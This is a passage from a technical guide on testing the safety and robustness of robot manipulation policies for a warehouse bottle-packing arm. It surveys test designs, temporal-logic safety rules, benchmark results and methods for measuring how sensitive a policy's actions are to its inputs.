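| One factor at a time | 19 | 950, at 50 per condition | 16 hours |
| Pairwise | About 15 | 750, at 50 per condition | 12.5 hours |
| Every combination | 19,683 | 19,683, at one per condition | Two weeks without a break |
| Random joint | New draw each trial | 3,000 | 50 hours |

Pairwise testing takes less testing than changing one factor at a time because each condition covers many pairs at once. But each condition changes six of the nine factors on average, so when a bottle falls, the testers need further trials to find the cause. The design can also miss a failure that occurs only when three factors combine.

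Fifty trials will almost certainly expose a setting that causes a hazardous event one time in ten, but they have only a 5% chance of exposing one that does so one time in 1,000. The random design is the only practical one of the four that directly measures the average rate in the claim. The table gives 3,000 trials because, if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be only a 5% chance of completing that many without a hazardous event.

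Random trials rarely include unusual combinations. Suppose clear bottles make up 10% of the work, the lamps are on for 20% of it, and the camera is misaligned by more than one degree for 1%. If these vary independently, 3,000 trials would include all three together 0.6 times on average. But they may not be independent, since the clear bottles could arrive with the evening delivery, when the lamps are on. Testers should therefore sample whole situations from the site's records instead of sampling each factor separately.

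A sensible order is to change one factor at a time while engineers can still fix the policy, then test pairs of factors, and run the random trials on the final version. The team should write down every setting beforehand, as Cui and colleagues did in a file of 107,000 entries. Otherwise someone may be tempted to leave out a trial that went badly, on the grounds that the lamp was slightly off.

### Why task success is the wrong measure

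The two Libero benchmarks above count a trial as a success if the objects end up where the task requires, even if the arm knocked something over on the way.

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores task success and safety separately. Its benchmark has 200 simulated household tasks, such as taking a cup from crowded tableware or closing a jar before lifting it. Each task has a goal and a safety rule, so a trial can end in safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. The team fine-tuned four models on demonstrations that followed the rules. Depending on the model, 6% to 21% of successful trials still broke a rule. Two of the models succeeded almost equally often, in 32.0% and 31.8% of trials, but one broke a rule in 23.8% of trials and the other in 17.5%.

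Counting violations alone has the opposite weakness, because an arm that does nothing breaks no rules. Before the extra training, three of the models appeared safe in 78 to 83% of trials. In roughly half to four-fifths of those safe trials, they never touched the task's objects. When they did touch one, they broke a rule 30 to 54% of the time.

The bottle arm's claim limits hazardous events per attempt. If a new version of the policy froze above the crate in half its attempts, the rate of hazardous events could halve without the arm handling any bottle more safely. The testers should therefore also report hazardous events per bottle lifted.

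### Writing safety rules over time

Many hazards depend on the order of events. Opening the gripper is correct when the shelf is under the bottle and dangerous a second earlier, and a bottle may stand in the right place for a moment before it topples. Peng and colleagues and Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, both write their rules in linear temporal logic, a notation that combines simple true-or-false statements with words such as "always", "until" and "eventually". One of SafeManip's rules requires every released object to settle. For the bottle arm, it could read:

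G (released → (¬late U settled))

G means "always", → means "implies", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". In words, whenever the gripper lets go of a bottle, the bottle must settle before time runs out. Each statement needs a definition that a computer can check:

- *Released* is true at the moment when the gripper stops holding the bottle.
- *Settled* is true when the bottle stands upright with its whole base on the shelf, moves slower than 5 centimetres a second, turns slower than about 14 degrees a second, and is more than a centimetre from the gripper. The speeds and the gap are SafeManip's.
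- *Late* becomes true two seconds after release if the bottle has not settled. SafeManip allows five seconds, and the two seconds here are invented.

Software converts the formula into a small state machine that reads the statements 20 times a second. After the gripper releases a bottle, the machine records a violation if the bottle doesn't settle before time runs out; otherwise it goes back to waiting for the next release. After a violation, SafeManip's monitors reset once the situation has recovered, so they can count several violations in one trial.

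The details of the failure definition have to suit the hazard. Peng and colleagues end a trial once its goal has held for ten steps, or half a second, which could be too soon to see a bottle topple. The warehouse should keep recording for at least two seconds after release. SafeManip doesn't count forbidden contacts that last a second or less, but a much shorter tap can knock over a bottle. In its crowded-tableware tasks, ManiGuard counts an object as upright until it leans 45 degrees. A full bottle falls once it leans a little under 20 degrees, so that limit would catch the fall but miss a dangerous wobble. An elbow hitting a bottle already on the shelf needs a separate rule, because the release rule doesn't cover it.

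SafeManip has ten rule templates in eight categories, including collisions, unstable grips and reaching into half-open drawers. Huang and colleagues applied them to seven models, with 50 trials per task. Five of the models attempted 50 simulated kitchen tasks from the larger RoboCasa365 collection, and each broke at least one rule in 29 to 42% of its trials. The team also divided violations by the number of times a rule applied, so that a robot would not look worse just because it did more. When they compared three ways of training one model, success ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, but the violation rate stayed at about 0.05 each time a rule applied.

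These results depend on the monitors being accurate. SafeManip's monitors reported violations in 0.73% of rule checks on human demonstrations of the kitchen tasks, compared with 6.6% for the models. A human reviewer agreed with all 81 violations the monitors found in the demonstrations for both sets of tasks, which is good evidence against false alarms. The reviewer checked only 19 cases the monitors had passed, so there is less evidence about violations they miss.

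### When only the observations change

ManiGuard also shows how to combine safety rules with perturbations. Peng and colleagues ran each task in its normal form and with four changes, made one at a time: a new colour for the main object, a reworded instruction, moved objects, and a different room. The safety rule stayed the same throughout. With 200 tasks, five conditions and three repeats, each model completed 3,000 trials.

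Safe successes fell when the object's colour or the room changed, even though these changes affect only what the cameras see. The model with the best normal result, a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5, had 179 safe successes in 600 normal trials, 142 with a recoloured object and 131 in a different room. Each model had its own weak point. Rewording the instruction, for example, left SmolVLA with almost no safe successes.

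The π0.5 model broke a rule in 105 of the normal trials, 117 of the recoloured ones and 120 of those in a different room, so most of the lost safe successes became failures that broke no rule. The change of room reduced safe success by 27%, but the relevant figure for the bottle arm's safety claim is the number of trials with a violation, which rose by only 14%.

Peng and colleagues then repeated some tasks on a real arm, running 30 trials for each of 12 combinations of model and condition. The correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.88 for safe success but only 0.09 for violations. The same unsafe behaviour appeared on the real arm, though not at the rate the simulator predicted.

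The real trials also needed a person to judge safety, because the monitors read object positions from the simulator. In the packing room, a camera facing the shelf could track how far each bottle leans and whether it stays upright. The warehouse would first have to stage some falls and near misses, including a few behind other bottles, to find out how many the camera fails to detect.

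## Measuring how much inputs change the robot's actions

A trial of the bottle arm takes a minute, but the policy turns one set of observations into a chunk of commands in a fraction of a second. Testers can therefore change an input thousands of times on a computer and record how the commands change, without moving the arm. These tests can't replace trials because they don't show whether a bottle would fall, but they can show which inputs the policy depends on and which trials are worth running.

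### The Jacobian

Input sensitivity has a standard mathematical form, the Jacobian, which is a table of derivatives. It has a row for each number the policy puts out and a column for each number it receives. The entry in row i and column j is

J_ij = ∂a_i / ∂x_j

where a_i is an output and x_j an input. It gives the rate at which that output changes as that input changes. If the inputs change by a small amount Δx, the outputs change by about J Δx.

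The bottle arm executes eight commands per chunk, each with seven numbers (six joints and the gripper), so its Jacobian has 56 rows. The Jacobian has six columns for the joint readings and 301,056 for the two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which makes nearly 17 million entries. That is too many to read, so testers either summarise it or choose inputs with a physical meaning. In a simulator, for example, they can move a bottle sideways by a few millimetres, render both camera images again, and treat the bottle's position as the input.

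Part of such a Jacobian might look like this (all figures invented):

| Shift in the gripper's target | Per 1 mm the bottle moves right | Per 1° error in the elbow reading | Per 1% the lamp brightens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 0.9 mm | 0.3 mm | 0.2 mm |
| Up or down | 0.0 mm | 1.1 mm | 0.0 mm |

The gripper's target should change when the bottle moves, but not when the lamp's brightness changes. The columns have different units, so testers have to multiply each entry by the range they measured on site before comparing them. If the lamp varies by 20%, its entry of 0.2 means it can shift the target by 4 mm. If the elbow reading drifts by at most half a degree, it can shift the target by about half a millimetre. Lighting therefore deserves more trials than the elbow sensor.

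Testers should also check how the policy's outputs represent positions. Some policies express each position in a chunk as a step from the previous one, so errors add up along the chunk. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the worst-case error in this format grows by a factor of about (2k+1)/π for a chunk of k commands, which is more than ten for the bottle arm's 16-command chunks. The error does not grow this way if the policy gives each position directly or as a displacement from the start of the chunk. For a policy that outputs steps, testers should add up the steps and measure how far the gripper's target moves, because the raw outputs would make the policy look less sensitive than it is.

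### Finite differences

The most direct way to estimate a derivative is to change the input slightly in both directions and compare the outputs. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, did this for simulated arms whose policies receive an object's position as numbers instead of images. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the probe states, which are the recorded moments at which to measure. Malili took the first 40 demonstrations of each task at five moments between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the start, which gave 200 states, all before the gripper grasped anything.
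2. Choose a step size. Malili moved the position reading 5 mm each way. A far smaller step can vanish in rounding errors, and a far larger one can hide a bend in the response. If steps of 2, 5 and 10 mm give different derivatives, no single number describes the sensitivity.
3. Update every input that depends on the changed one. Malili's policies also received the object's position relative to the gripper, so that had to change too.
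4. Run the policy on both versions. If the policy uses random numbers, give it the same ones both times.
5. Subtract one output from the other and divide by the distance between the two inputs, here 10 mm.
6. Discard states in which the commands are close to their limit. Malili left out those where the commanded movement reached 80% of the maximum, because a command that can't grow any further looks insensitive.

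The fourth step matters for diffusion policies. Suppose their random starting numbers alone shift the bottle arm's target with a standard deviation of 4 mm, while moving the bottle by 10 mm shifts it by 2 mm (invented figures). The average difference over eight pairs of runs would have a random error of about 2 mm, as large as the effect, if every run used fresh random numbers. If both runs in a pair start from the same numbers, most of that error cancels out. Malili averaged over eight sets of random numbers in each state.

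An average across runs can also mislead. If a policy can pass a bottle on the left or the right, a tiny change in the image may switch its route in some runs. The average would then show a moderate shift that did not occur in any single run, so testers should also keep each run's result.

The choice of probe states can decide the result. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) measured how strongly a VLA's commands depended on its random starting numbers at 855 moments in four Libero demonstrations. The dependence peaked when the gripper switched between open and closed. These derivatives are with respect to the random numbers, not the observations, but they suggest that evenly spaced probes could miss short bursts of sensitivity. The bottle arm's gripper closes once and opens once in 400 commands, so testers should add probe states around both moments. Malili's probes all come before the grasp, so they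 don't measure sensitivity at release.

Small errors also grow more from some states than from others. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tested how well a model could predict, from camera images and joint readings alone, whether a small error in the arm's movement would grow or die away. Given one state where the error would grow and one where it would die away, the model ranked them correctly 63 to 94% of the time, depending on the task and the type of state. It was much worse at predicting how fast an error would grow. A model like this could help testers choose which states to probe, but it couldn't replace the measurement.

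### Hiding parts of the image

An image has no single number to change, so testers often hide part of it. Duan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views*, used this method on a real two-armed robot with a camera on each wrist and, in some versions, a third at head height. They divided one camera's image into a 14-by-14 grid, hid each cell with a probability of one half, and filled the gaps with the image's average colour. They repeated this with 512 random patterns and measured how far each resulting action chunk departed from the one produced from the full image. A cell's score is the average departure over the patterns that hid it. To compare cameras, they hid each camera's whole image in turn and calculated that camera's share of the total change.

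A camera can contribute little at most moments and still provide the one fact the robot needs, such as which slot is free. At selected moments in three tasks, the head camera's share of the measured influence was only 10 to 14%. Yet when the wrist cameras had a narrow view, a policy trained with a cropped head image completed a plate-stacking task in nine of ten trials, while one trained without it never did. On a task with four objects to put away, adding the cropped head image reduced completed trials from six in ten to three in ten. Duan and colleagues warn that their maps are not evidence of success.

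The filling matters too, because a grey patch is unlike anything in the training data and the policy may react to the patch itself. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) describes a version that blurs the hidden cells instead of blanking them. *VLA-Trace* (2026) chose regions by their meaning (the target object, the gripper, the robot's body and the background) and tried several fillings, some of which also weaken an object's outline. It interprets each result in light of both the region and the filling. For the bottle arm, testers could cover a bottle once with grey and once with a picture of the empty crate. If only the grey patch changes the commands, the policy is probably reacting to the patch.

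*CondenseVLA* (2026) includes heat maps that could be mistaken for evidence about actions. They show how much an internal feature of the model changes when a patch covers part of the image, and the paper states that this is not a change in the predicted actions. The paper also scales the colours separately for each image, so a bright region in one may represent a smaller effect than a dim region in another. Anyone who receives such a map from a supplier should ask what it measures and how its colours were scaled.

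*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports closed-loop tests on six models in which masks stayed in place while the robot worked. Hiding the gripper hurt performance most in all six, while hiding the target object or its container did considerably less harm. According to the paper, the policies could often make up for a hidden object with what they had learned about where objects usually are. This counts as robustness in a benchmark, but in the packing room the arm could reach for a bottle's usual position when the bottle has moved or someone's hand is there.

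Masking tests need a control that blanks other parts of the input, and *See like a Robot* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) added one. Its VLA receives a second, image-like grid that gives the 3D position of the surface at each pixel. Blanking the positions of the target object and the robot cut success on eight simulated tasks from 52.9% to 42.1%. Success was 51.5% with a mask of the same size in an irrelevant place and 52.5% with the same number of scattered pixels blanked. The drop therefore came from losing the information about the object and robot, not from masking in itself. Because the mask covered both together, the result doesn't show which mattered more, though the LIBERO-VPro tests suggest it could have been the robot.

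### Gradients

The software that trains neural networks can also calculate derivatives exactly, without changing any input. Lee and colleagues used this method to calculate the derivatives of the arm's next 25 movements before they tried the masks. The derivatives with respect to the position grid were largest on the target object, while those with respect to the ordinary colour image were more spread out.

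For a large model, even this calculation needs a shortcut. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) studies models that predict both future video and the robot's commands. A separate pretrained network turns each camera image into a 14 by 14 grid of features with 1,024 numbers per cell. With two cameras and 224 output numbers, the Jacobian has about 90 million entries. The researchers gave the outputs random plus and minus signs, added them up, and took the derivative of the sum. They repeated this eight or 16 times. The average squared size of these derivatives estimates the average for the whole Jacobian. They held the model's random starting numbers fixed throughout.

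The study compared four ways of feeding the features into the model. The design that made the robot's movements depend most on the features also had the highest success rate in perturbed scenes, at 84.0% compared with 73.9 to 78.7% for the others. High sensitivity is therefore not a defect if the input carries useful information. The evidence is thin because the gradients used to measure sensitivity come from only nine moments in three demonstrations.

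A gradient describes the effect of a vanishingly small change, but adding a real lamp or bottle to a scene changes many pixels by larger amounts. Gradients on internal features are even harder to interpret, because nobody can convert feature units into millimetres or degrees. Gradients can help engineers compare designs or choose which part of an image to examine next, but testers still need finite differences to measure the effect of a two-degree camera turn.

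### Joints

Joint-level sensitivity describes the arm, not how the policy responds to its inputs, although reports may call both "sensitivity". *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (Jo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) scores each joint by multiplying how far the gripper moves for a small turn of the joint by the share of the joint's range that the task uses.

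They compared these scores with the effect of simulated faults on a seven-jointed arm. One VLA succeeded in 96.6% of trials on the healthy arm. Its success rate fell to zero when the second joint from the base was locked, but only to 86.9% when the sixth was locked. Locking the last joint, next to the gripper, had a larger effect than locking the sixth, reducing success to 66.7%. The score may understate the last joint's importance because it measures only how far the gripper moves, not how it turns. Extra friction also caused many failures on tasks that the arm could still physically do, so the policy's reaction to the fault mattered as well as the arm's geometry.

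Geometry alone shows which of the bottle arm's joint sensors need the closest checks. If the motor controller relies on a reading that is three degrees off, a joint 80 centimetres from the gripper puts the gripper about 4 centimetres out of place, while a joint 10 centimetres away puts it out by about 0.5 centimetres. The policy also responds to the wrong reading, and only a test that includes the policy can measure that effect.

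### How a policy learns to discount a noisy reading

Developers often add random errors to a policy's inputs during training to help it cope with imperfect sensors. Malili tested how much this reduces the policy's sensitivity, and whether the reduction protects the robot in use. The study used two simulated tasks, fitting a square nut over a peg (Square) and moving a can to a bin (Can), with 200 human demonstrations of each. Each policy received 23 numbers describing the object and the gripper. Malili added random errors to the object's position in the training data, with a standard deviation, s, of 6, 12 or 24 mm in the first experiments. Half the policies were diffusion policies and half were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simpler networks that always give the same chunk of actions for the same observation.

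Besides the reading, the gripper's own position indicates where the object is, because the people who recorded the demonstrations could see the object and steered the gripper towards it. Malili calls this second clue a proprioceptive anchor, after proprioception, a body's sense of its own position.

Let W be the object's true position. The reading is Y = W + ε, where the error ε has variance s². The estimate from the gripper's position is m, and its error has variance V. A policy can combine the two by starting from m and moving a fraction α of the way towards the reading:

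Ŵ = m + α(Y − m)

If the two errors are independent, the expected squared error of this combined estimate is (1 − α)²V + α²s². It is smallest where its derivative with respect to α is zero, that is, where −2(1 − α)V + 2αs² = 0. Solving for α gives

α = V / (V + s²)

The weight on the reading, α, falls as the reading gets noisier or the anchor gets more accurate. Without noise, s is zero and α is 1. Because the reading affects the actions only through Ŵ, a noise-trained policy's sensitivity to the reading should be α times that of a policy trained on clean readings. Testers can therefore measure both sensitivities with finite differences and divide the first by the second to get α.

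For diffusion policies on Square, the anchor's typical error, √V, was about 6.5 mm. With s = 12 mm, α is 42.25 / (42.25 + 144), or about 0.23. If the reading jumps by 10 mm, the policy's aim should shift by only 2.3 mm.

That figure matches the measured value, but Malili calculated V from the sensitivity of the policies trained with 12 mm of noise, so the match doesn't test the formula. Malili tested it by using the same V to predict α at other noise levels. Before training the policies concerned, Malili recorded ten predictions and the rule for judging them in timestamped files. The baseline for comparison was errors-in-variables regression, the classical statistical treatment of noisy inputs, which uses the same formula but takes V from a simple model fitted to the demonstrations. On Square, that model gives a √V of about 30 mm, which would make α 0.86 at 12 mm of noise.

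| Task and policy | Training noise | Measured α | Malili's prediction | Classical prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, MLP | 24 mm | 0.315 | 0.295 | 0.597 |
| Square, MLP | 6 mm | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.959 |
| Square, diffusion | 24 mm | 0.093 | 0.071 | 0.598 |
| Square, diffusion | 6 mm | 0.431 | 0.525 | 0.960 |
| Can, MLP | 24 mm | 0.389 | 0.349 | 0.551 |
| Can, MLP | 6 mm | 0.814 | 0.849 | 0.941 |
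| Can, diffusion | 24 mm | 0.087 | 0.082 | 0.564 |
| Can, diffusion | 6 mm | 0.527 | 0.542 | 0.946 |
| Can, diffusion | 9 mm | 0.354 | 0.359 | 0.888 |
| Can, diffusion | 18 mm | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.683 |

Malili's predictions had an average error of 0.025, compared with 0.37 for the classical predictions. All ten of Malili's predictions fell within the tolerances set in advance (0.10 for nine and 0.05 for the other), and none of the classical predictions did. Malili's largest error was 0.094, for diffusion on Square at 6 mm. The classical method uses only the data, so it gives almost the same value for both kinds of policy, but their measured values on Square at 24 mm differ by a factor of three.

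A policy could also reach the same low sensitivity by treating every reading as less accurate than it is and aiming closer to the object's average position. With α at 0.25, it would aim 75 mm short of a can 100 mm from the average position, even with a perfect reading. Malili's diffusion policies on Can missed by less than half a millimetre on that scale, which rules out this explanation for their low sensitivity.

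The amount of training data also affects α. For MLPs trained with 12 mm of noise on Square, α was 0.60 with 200 demonstrations but only 0.36 with 50. With less data, the network fits the training examples more closely than new ones, so it relies too much on the anchor. Low sensitivity to sensor error can therefore result from too few demonstrations.

### Why the protection disappears in closed loop

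In the demonstrations, a person who could see the object steered the gripper, so the gripper's position was independent evidence about the object. When the policy steers, the gripper's position depends on earlier readings, so it is no longer evidence independent of them.

Suppose the reading is always 10 mm too far to the right. The first chunk moves the aim only 2.3 mm to the right, which matches the open-loop figure. But the gripper is now further right than it should be, so the anchor has moved too, and the next chunk adds a fraction of the remaining error. If the anchor carried over the previous estimate, the aim would be 7.3 mm off after five chunks and 9.3 mm off after ten (four seconds on the bottle arm). This model is simplified, but a more general argument in Malili's paper leads to the same conclusion. Until the gripper touches the can, a policy with a constant 10 mm error receives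 exactly the inputs it would receive if the readings were right and the can stood 10 mm further over. A competent policy would go to a can in that position, so the policy with the error must go there too and miss the real can by 10 mm, whatever its α.

The argument doesn't cover random errors, which partly cancel out. But constant errors are common in practice, for example from a badly calibrated sensor.

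Malili tested the argument by shifting the reading by 10 mm for entire trials and recording the gripper's position relative to the can or nut when it began to close. Closed-loop sensitivity is how far this position moved per millimetre of reading error, compared with a policy trained on clean readings. Of 24 noise-trained policies, 15 met the criteria set in advance, which required that they could do the task with clean readings and that their α was far enough below 1 to tell the two outcomes apart. Closed-loop sensitivity exceeded α in all 15, although for one of them the margin of error extended down to α.

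Malili had also registered a stricter prediction, that every policy would follow the false reading fully, but only eight of the 15 did. The other seven followed it only partway. Three of these were MLPs, and when Malili moved the real object instead of the reading, they followed it only 60 to 81% of the way. They responded too weakly to the object's position in general, which doesn't protect them against a false reading. Malili didn't repeat this check on the other four, which were diffusion policies, so they may have kept some real protection.

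Noise training also made the diffusion policies worse at the task. On Can, with perfect readings, the success rate fell from 1.00 for the clean policies to 0.88, 0.65 and 0.22 for those trained with 6, 12 and 24 mm of noise. Even when the readings contained 12 mm of random noise, no group of noise-trained diffusion policies did better on average than the clean ones. The diffusion policies that looked most robust in the open-loop test succeeded least often when run on the task. For MLPs, α was only weakly related to success, and on Square the noise-trained MLPs handled noisy readings better than the clean ones.

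Malili noticed the link between α and success after seeing the results, then tested it on new diffusion policies trained with 9 and 18 mm of noise. Before these policies attempted any trials, a curve fitted to the earlier policies predicted success rates of 0.760 and 0.402 from their measured α. The new policies achieved 0.758 and 0.375. But α falls whenever training noise rises, and a curve based on the noise level alone predicted almost the same rates, 0.747 and 0.397. The experiment therefore can't show that low sensitivity causes the failures. Separating the effect of α from that of training noise would require comparing policies with different α but the same training noise, for instance by varying the number of demonstrations.

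All of these experiments ran in simulation, with a short list of numbers as input and mostly independent, normally distributed errors. Real errors depend on the camera's viewpoint and on what blocks its view. They arise inside policies that work from images, and nobody has yet tested the formula on those policies. Malili trained each version only twice, from different random seeds, and ran 30 to 60 trials per policy in the success tests. The formula also fails for directions in which the object hardly moves in the demonstrations. The nut's position varied by only 1.4 mm along one axis, so the formula predicts that the diffusion policies would almost ignore readings along it, but they remained about as sensitive to those readings as to readings along the other axis.

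The argument about constant errors needs fewer assumptions than the formula, but it applies exactly only if every input changes as it would if the object had moved. Turning the bottle arm's overhead camera by half a degree shifts its view by about 17 mm at two metres. The shelf and the arm shift in that image along with the bottle, and the wrist camera still shows where the bottle really is. The policy might use these clues to correct its aim or ignore them. Testers can find out by running pairs of simulated trials from the same starting arrangement, one with the camera turned, and comparing where the gripper closes.

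### Sensitivity figures in a safety argument

For the bottle arm, sensitivity figures are most useful for planning trials. If brighter lamps move the gripper's target by 4 mm and a new background moves it by 0.3 mm (invented figures), the testers should run more of their trials on lighting, starting with the bottle types and shelf positions where the shift was largest. They can repeat the measurements overnight after every retraining and look for inputs whose effect has grown.

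Low sensitivity can be the more important finding, as with the dummy hand on the shelf. If adding the hand in 200 probe states barely changes the commands, testers have good evidence against relying on the policy for that hazard, and the designers have to depend on the force limit or a monitor. A large change in the commands would be much weaker evidence for relying on the policy, because the new commands might still move the gripper into the hand.

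No sensitivity figure can support the claim of fewer than 1 hazardous event per 1,000 attempts. The measurements cover only small input changes at chosen moments, so the largest measured value is not an upper limit. Small errors can also grow as the arm moves. The measurements leave out contact, such as a wet bottle sliding through the gripper's pads. The harm from an error also depends on where it happens. A 4 mm aiming error makes no difference in the middle of the shelf, but in the outermost row it could leave a bottle standing partly over the aisle.

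## Reading the results of perturbed trials

Research teams have run hundreds of thousands of closed-loop trials with perturbations, nearly all in simulation. Their results can help the warehouse decide which conditions to test first. But the success rates are easy to misread, because they depend heavily on how each team trained its policies and how strong it made the perturbations.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven factors in the simulated Libero tasks and tested ten models. The table gives success rates, in percent, for four of the models, all publicly available VLAs. π0 is the predecessor of Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Image noise includes blur and fog, and a layout change adds objects or moves the target.

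| Model | Normal | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 56 | 32 | 80 | 89 | 93 | 76 | 74 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95 | 10 | 39 | 71 | 77 | 94 | 50 | 70 |
| π0 | 94 | 14 | 6 | 59 | 85 | 81 | 79 | 69 |
| UniVLA | 95 | 2 | 46 | 70 | 69 | 81 | 21 | 32 |

Moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose reduced success the most. Among layout changes, adding extra objects reduced the success of five models only slightly, but moving the target object reduced it a lot, so Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised where objects stand.

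The first two rows differ mainly because the perturbations moved only the outside camera, so a policy with a second camera on its wrist still had one familiar view. The wrist camera also helps explain why lighting mattered so little. When the team replaced the outside camera's image with a black one, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67% of trials. With both images black, success fell almost to zero.

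Some of the perturbations move the camera up to 75 degrees round the scene or double its distance, although Fei and colleagues call them modest. Others turn it 2 to 10 degrees on the spot, which is closer to what a trolley might do to the bottle arm's overhead camera. The figures in the table average over all of these changes. The team also removed tasks that all or most of the models could solve, which makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of the same changes. One model's success rate with altered starting poses fell from 31% to 22% after this selection. The benchmark's five difficulty levels depend on how many of four chosen models solved a task, so a tester can't convert them into degrees or brightness.

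### Policies that ignore an input

Rewording the instructions did less harm on average than any other change except a new background, but two further tests by Fei and colleagues showed that this was because the models hardly used the instructions. When they gave the models no instruction at all, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one suite of pick-and-place tasks, and its success fell clearly only on the longest tasks. When they changed the target to another object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the models usually went on picking up the original object.

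A policy can learn this habit when each scene in the demonstrations always appears with the same task, because the image alone is then enough to identify the task. The bottle arm's 400 demonstrations all came with one instruction, so its policy has probably learned to ignore the instruction. That does no harm while the task stays the same. But if someone typed "leave the clear bottles" or "stop", the arm might carry on as before, so the warehouse needs a stop button that does not go through the policy.

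In Colosseum V2, Morgan and colleagues compared π0.5 with ACT, which Zhao and colleagues introduced. They replaced the instruction with a paraphrase, an instruction for a different task, random English words, or nothing. ACT's success barely changed in any of the four cases, and the team suspects that it does not use its instructions. On two-armed tasks, π0.5 lost 64% of its normal success with paraphrases and 91% with random words. No policy should be expected to do the right task from random words, so only the paraphrase result counts against π0.5. A chart of average losses under "language perturbations" would still show ACT as the more robust policy.

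A policy can also use one part of an instruction and ignore another. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on a real arm to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back five centimetres, with 16 demonstrations of each. When they told it to rotate the banana, it usually went to the banana but moved it back instead. Over four such pairs of tasks, its average score was 96% for the combinations of object and action in the demonstrations and 38% for the swapped ones. A third of the score was for choosing the right object, so 38% overstates how often the policy followed the whole instruction.

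Sometimes a perturbation never reaches the policy. Tsagkas and colleagues' model, w²VLA, performed just as well when the wording changed, because a separate language model had already translated every version into the same fixed command. In a system like that, testers need to perturb the wording and check the translation.

Blanking an input is a quick way to check whether a policy uses it, but it can give the wrong answer. In LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues set all of the arm's readings of its own position to zero, and π0.5 still succeeded in 70.5% of trials, about the same rate as when one reading in ten repeated the previous value. The policy appeared to ignore these readings. But when the researchers added random errors of about 5 centimetres and 15 degrees to the reported gripper position, success fell to 31%. The policy could apparently work without the readings but couldn't disregard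 false ones. Testers should therefore try both blank and false values for each input. For the bottle arm, a joint sensor that drifts could be more dangerous than one that fails completely.

### Two perturbations at once

Fei and colleagues also tested whether two perturbations together do more harm than expected from their separate effects. They ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times with each of six perturbations and with each of the 15 possible pairs.

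Let s_0 be the success rate in normal trials, s_A and s_B the rates with one perturbation, and s_AB the rate with both. Dividing each rate by the sum of all four gives p_0, p_A, p_B and p_AB. These are the shares of all successes that each condition would contribute if the four had equal numbers of trials. The team's measure of interaction is a covariance:

Δ = p_AB − (p_A + p_AB)(p_B + p_AB)

Because the four shares add up to 1, this simplifies to p_AB p_0 − p_A p_B. It is zero when

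s_AB = s_A × s_B / s_0

In that case, each perturbation removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present. If Δ is negative, the two perturbations together remove more successes than they would in that case.

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of normal trials, 57.3% with the camera moved and 85.75% with a new background. Multiplying the last two rates and dividing by the first predicts 50.6% success with both changes together, but the measured rate was 37.7%. Success rates were below the predictions for all 15 pairs of changes, 12 of them by more than chance would easily explain.

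Whether a pair of perturbations does more harm than expected depends on how one combines their separate effects. On their own, a moved camera and a new starting pose lowered the model's 97% success rate by 40 and 58 points. With both together, the model succeeded in 19% of trials. That is slightly below the 23% expected from multiplying the effects, but above the 0% expected from adding the losses.

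The same formula works for the chance of avoiding a hazardous event. When such events are rare, the extra risks add up. Suppose the bottle arm causes 5 hazardous events per 10,000 attempts with green bottles in daylight, 10 with green bottles under the lamps and 15 with clear bottles in daylight (all figures here are invented). With no interaction, clear bottles under the lamps should cause about 5 + 5 + 10 = 20. If 80% of the work is green bottles in daylight, 10% green bottles under the lamps and 10% clear bottles under the lamps, the average is 7 per 10,000, which is within the limit of 10. If clear bottles under the lamps actually cause 100 events per 10,000, the average rises to 15 and the claim is false.

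### Results for newer policies

Policies have improved since LIBERO-Plus appeared in October 2025. Tsagkas and colleagues quote results from another paper in which π0.5 succeeded in 85% of the benchmark's trials, compared with 54% for π0 in the original study. With a moved camera, π0.5 succeeded in 72% of trials, compared with 14% for π0, and with a new starting pose it succeeded in 77%, compared with 6%.

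Chen and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Their seven policies succeeded in 79 to 97% of normal trials but only 40 to 63% of perturbed ones, and π0.5 had the highest rate in both. Covering 10 to 40% of the image was the most damaging perturbation, cutting success to a third of its normal level on average. Delaying the motor commands by one to five control steps cut it to just under half. With a five-step delay, a quarter of a second on the bottle arm, π0.5's success fell to 35%.

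Success depended heavily on the strength of some perturbations. π0.5 succeeded in 65% of trials with mild motion blur, 34.5% with medium blur, and 0.5% with the strongest blur. An average would hide these differences, so the warehouse would need to know how much its own images blur when the wrist camera moves.

Some of the losses in LIBERO-MOR look suspicious. Saving the camera image as a JPEG at 90% quality, a change people can hardly see, cut the success rate of π0.5 from 97% to 74.5%. Five other models lost between 22 and 34 points. π0.5 also did better as more objects were added to the table, succeeding in 75.5% of trials with one extra object, 82% with three and 93% with five. Chen and colleagues do not explain the loss with one object. Part of it may come from another difference between the normal and perturbed trials, such as the software that applies the changes. Testers can check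 for this by running trials through the perturbation software at zero strength. If success falls in those trials too, something in the test other than the perturbation is lowering it.

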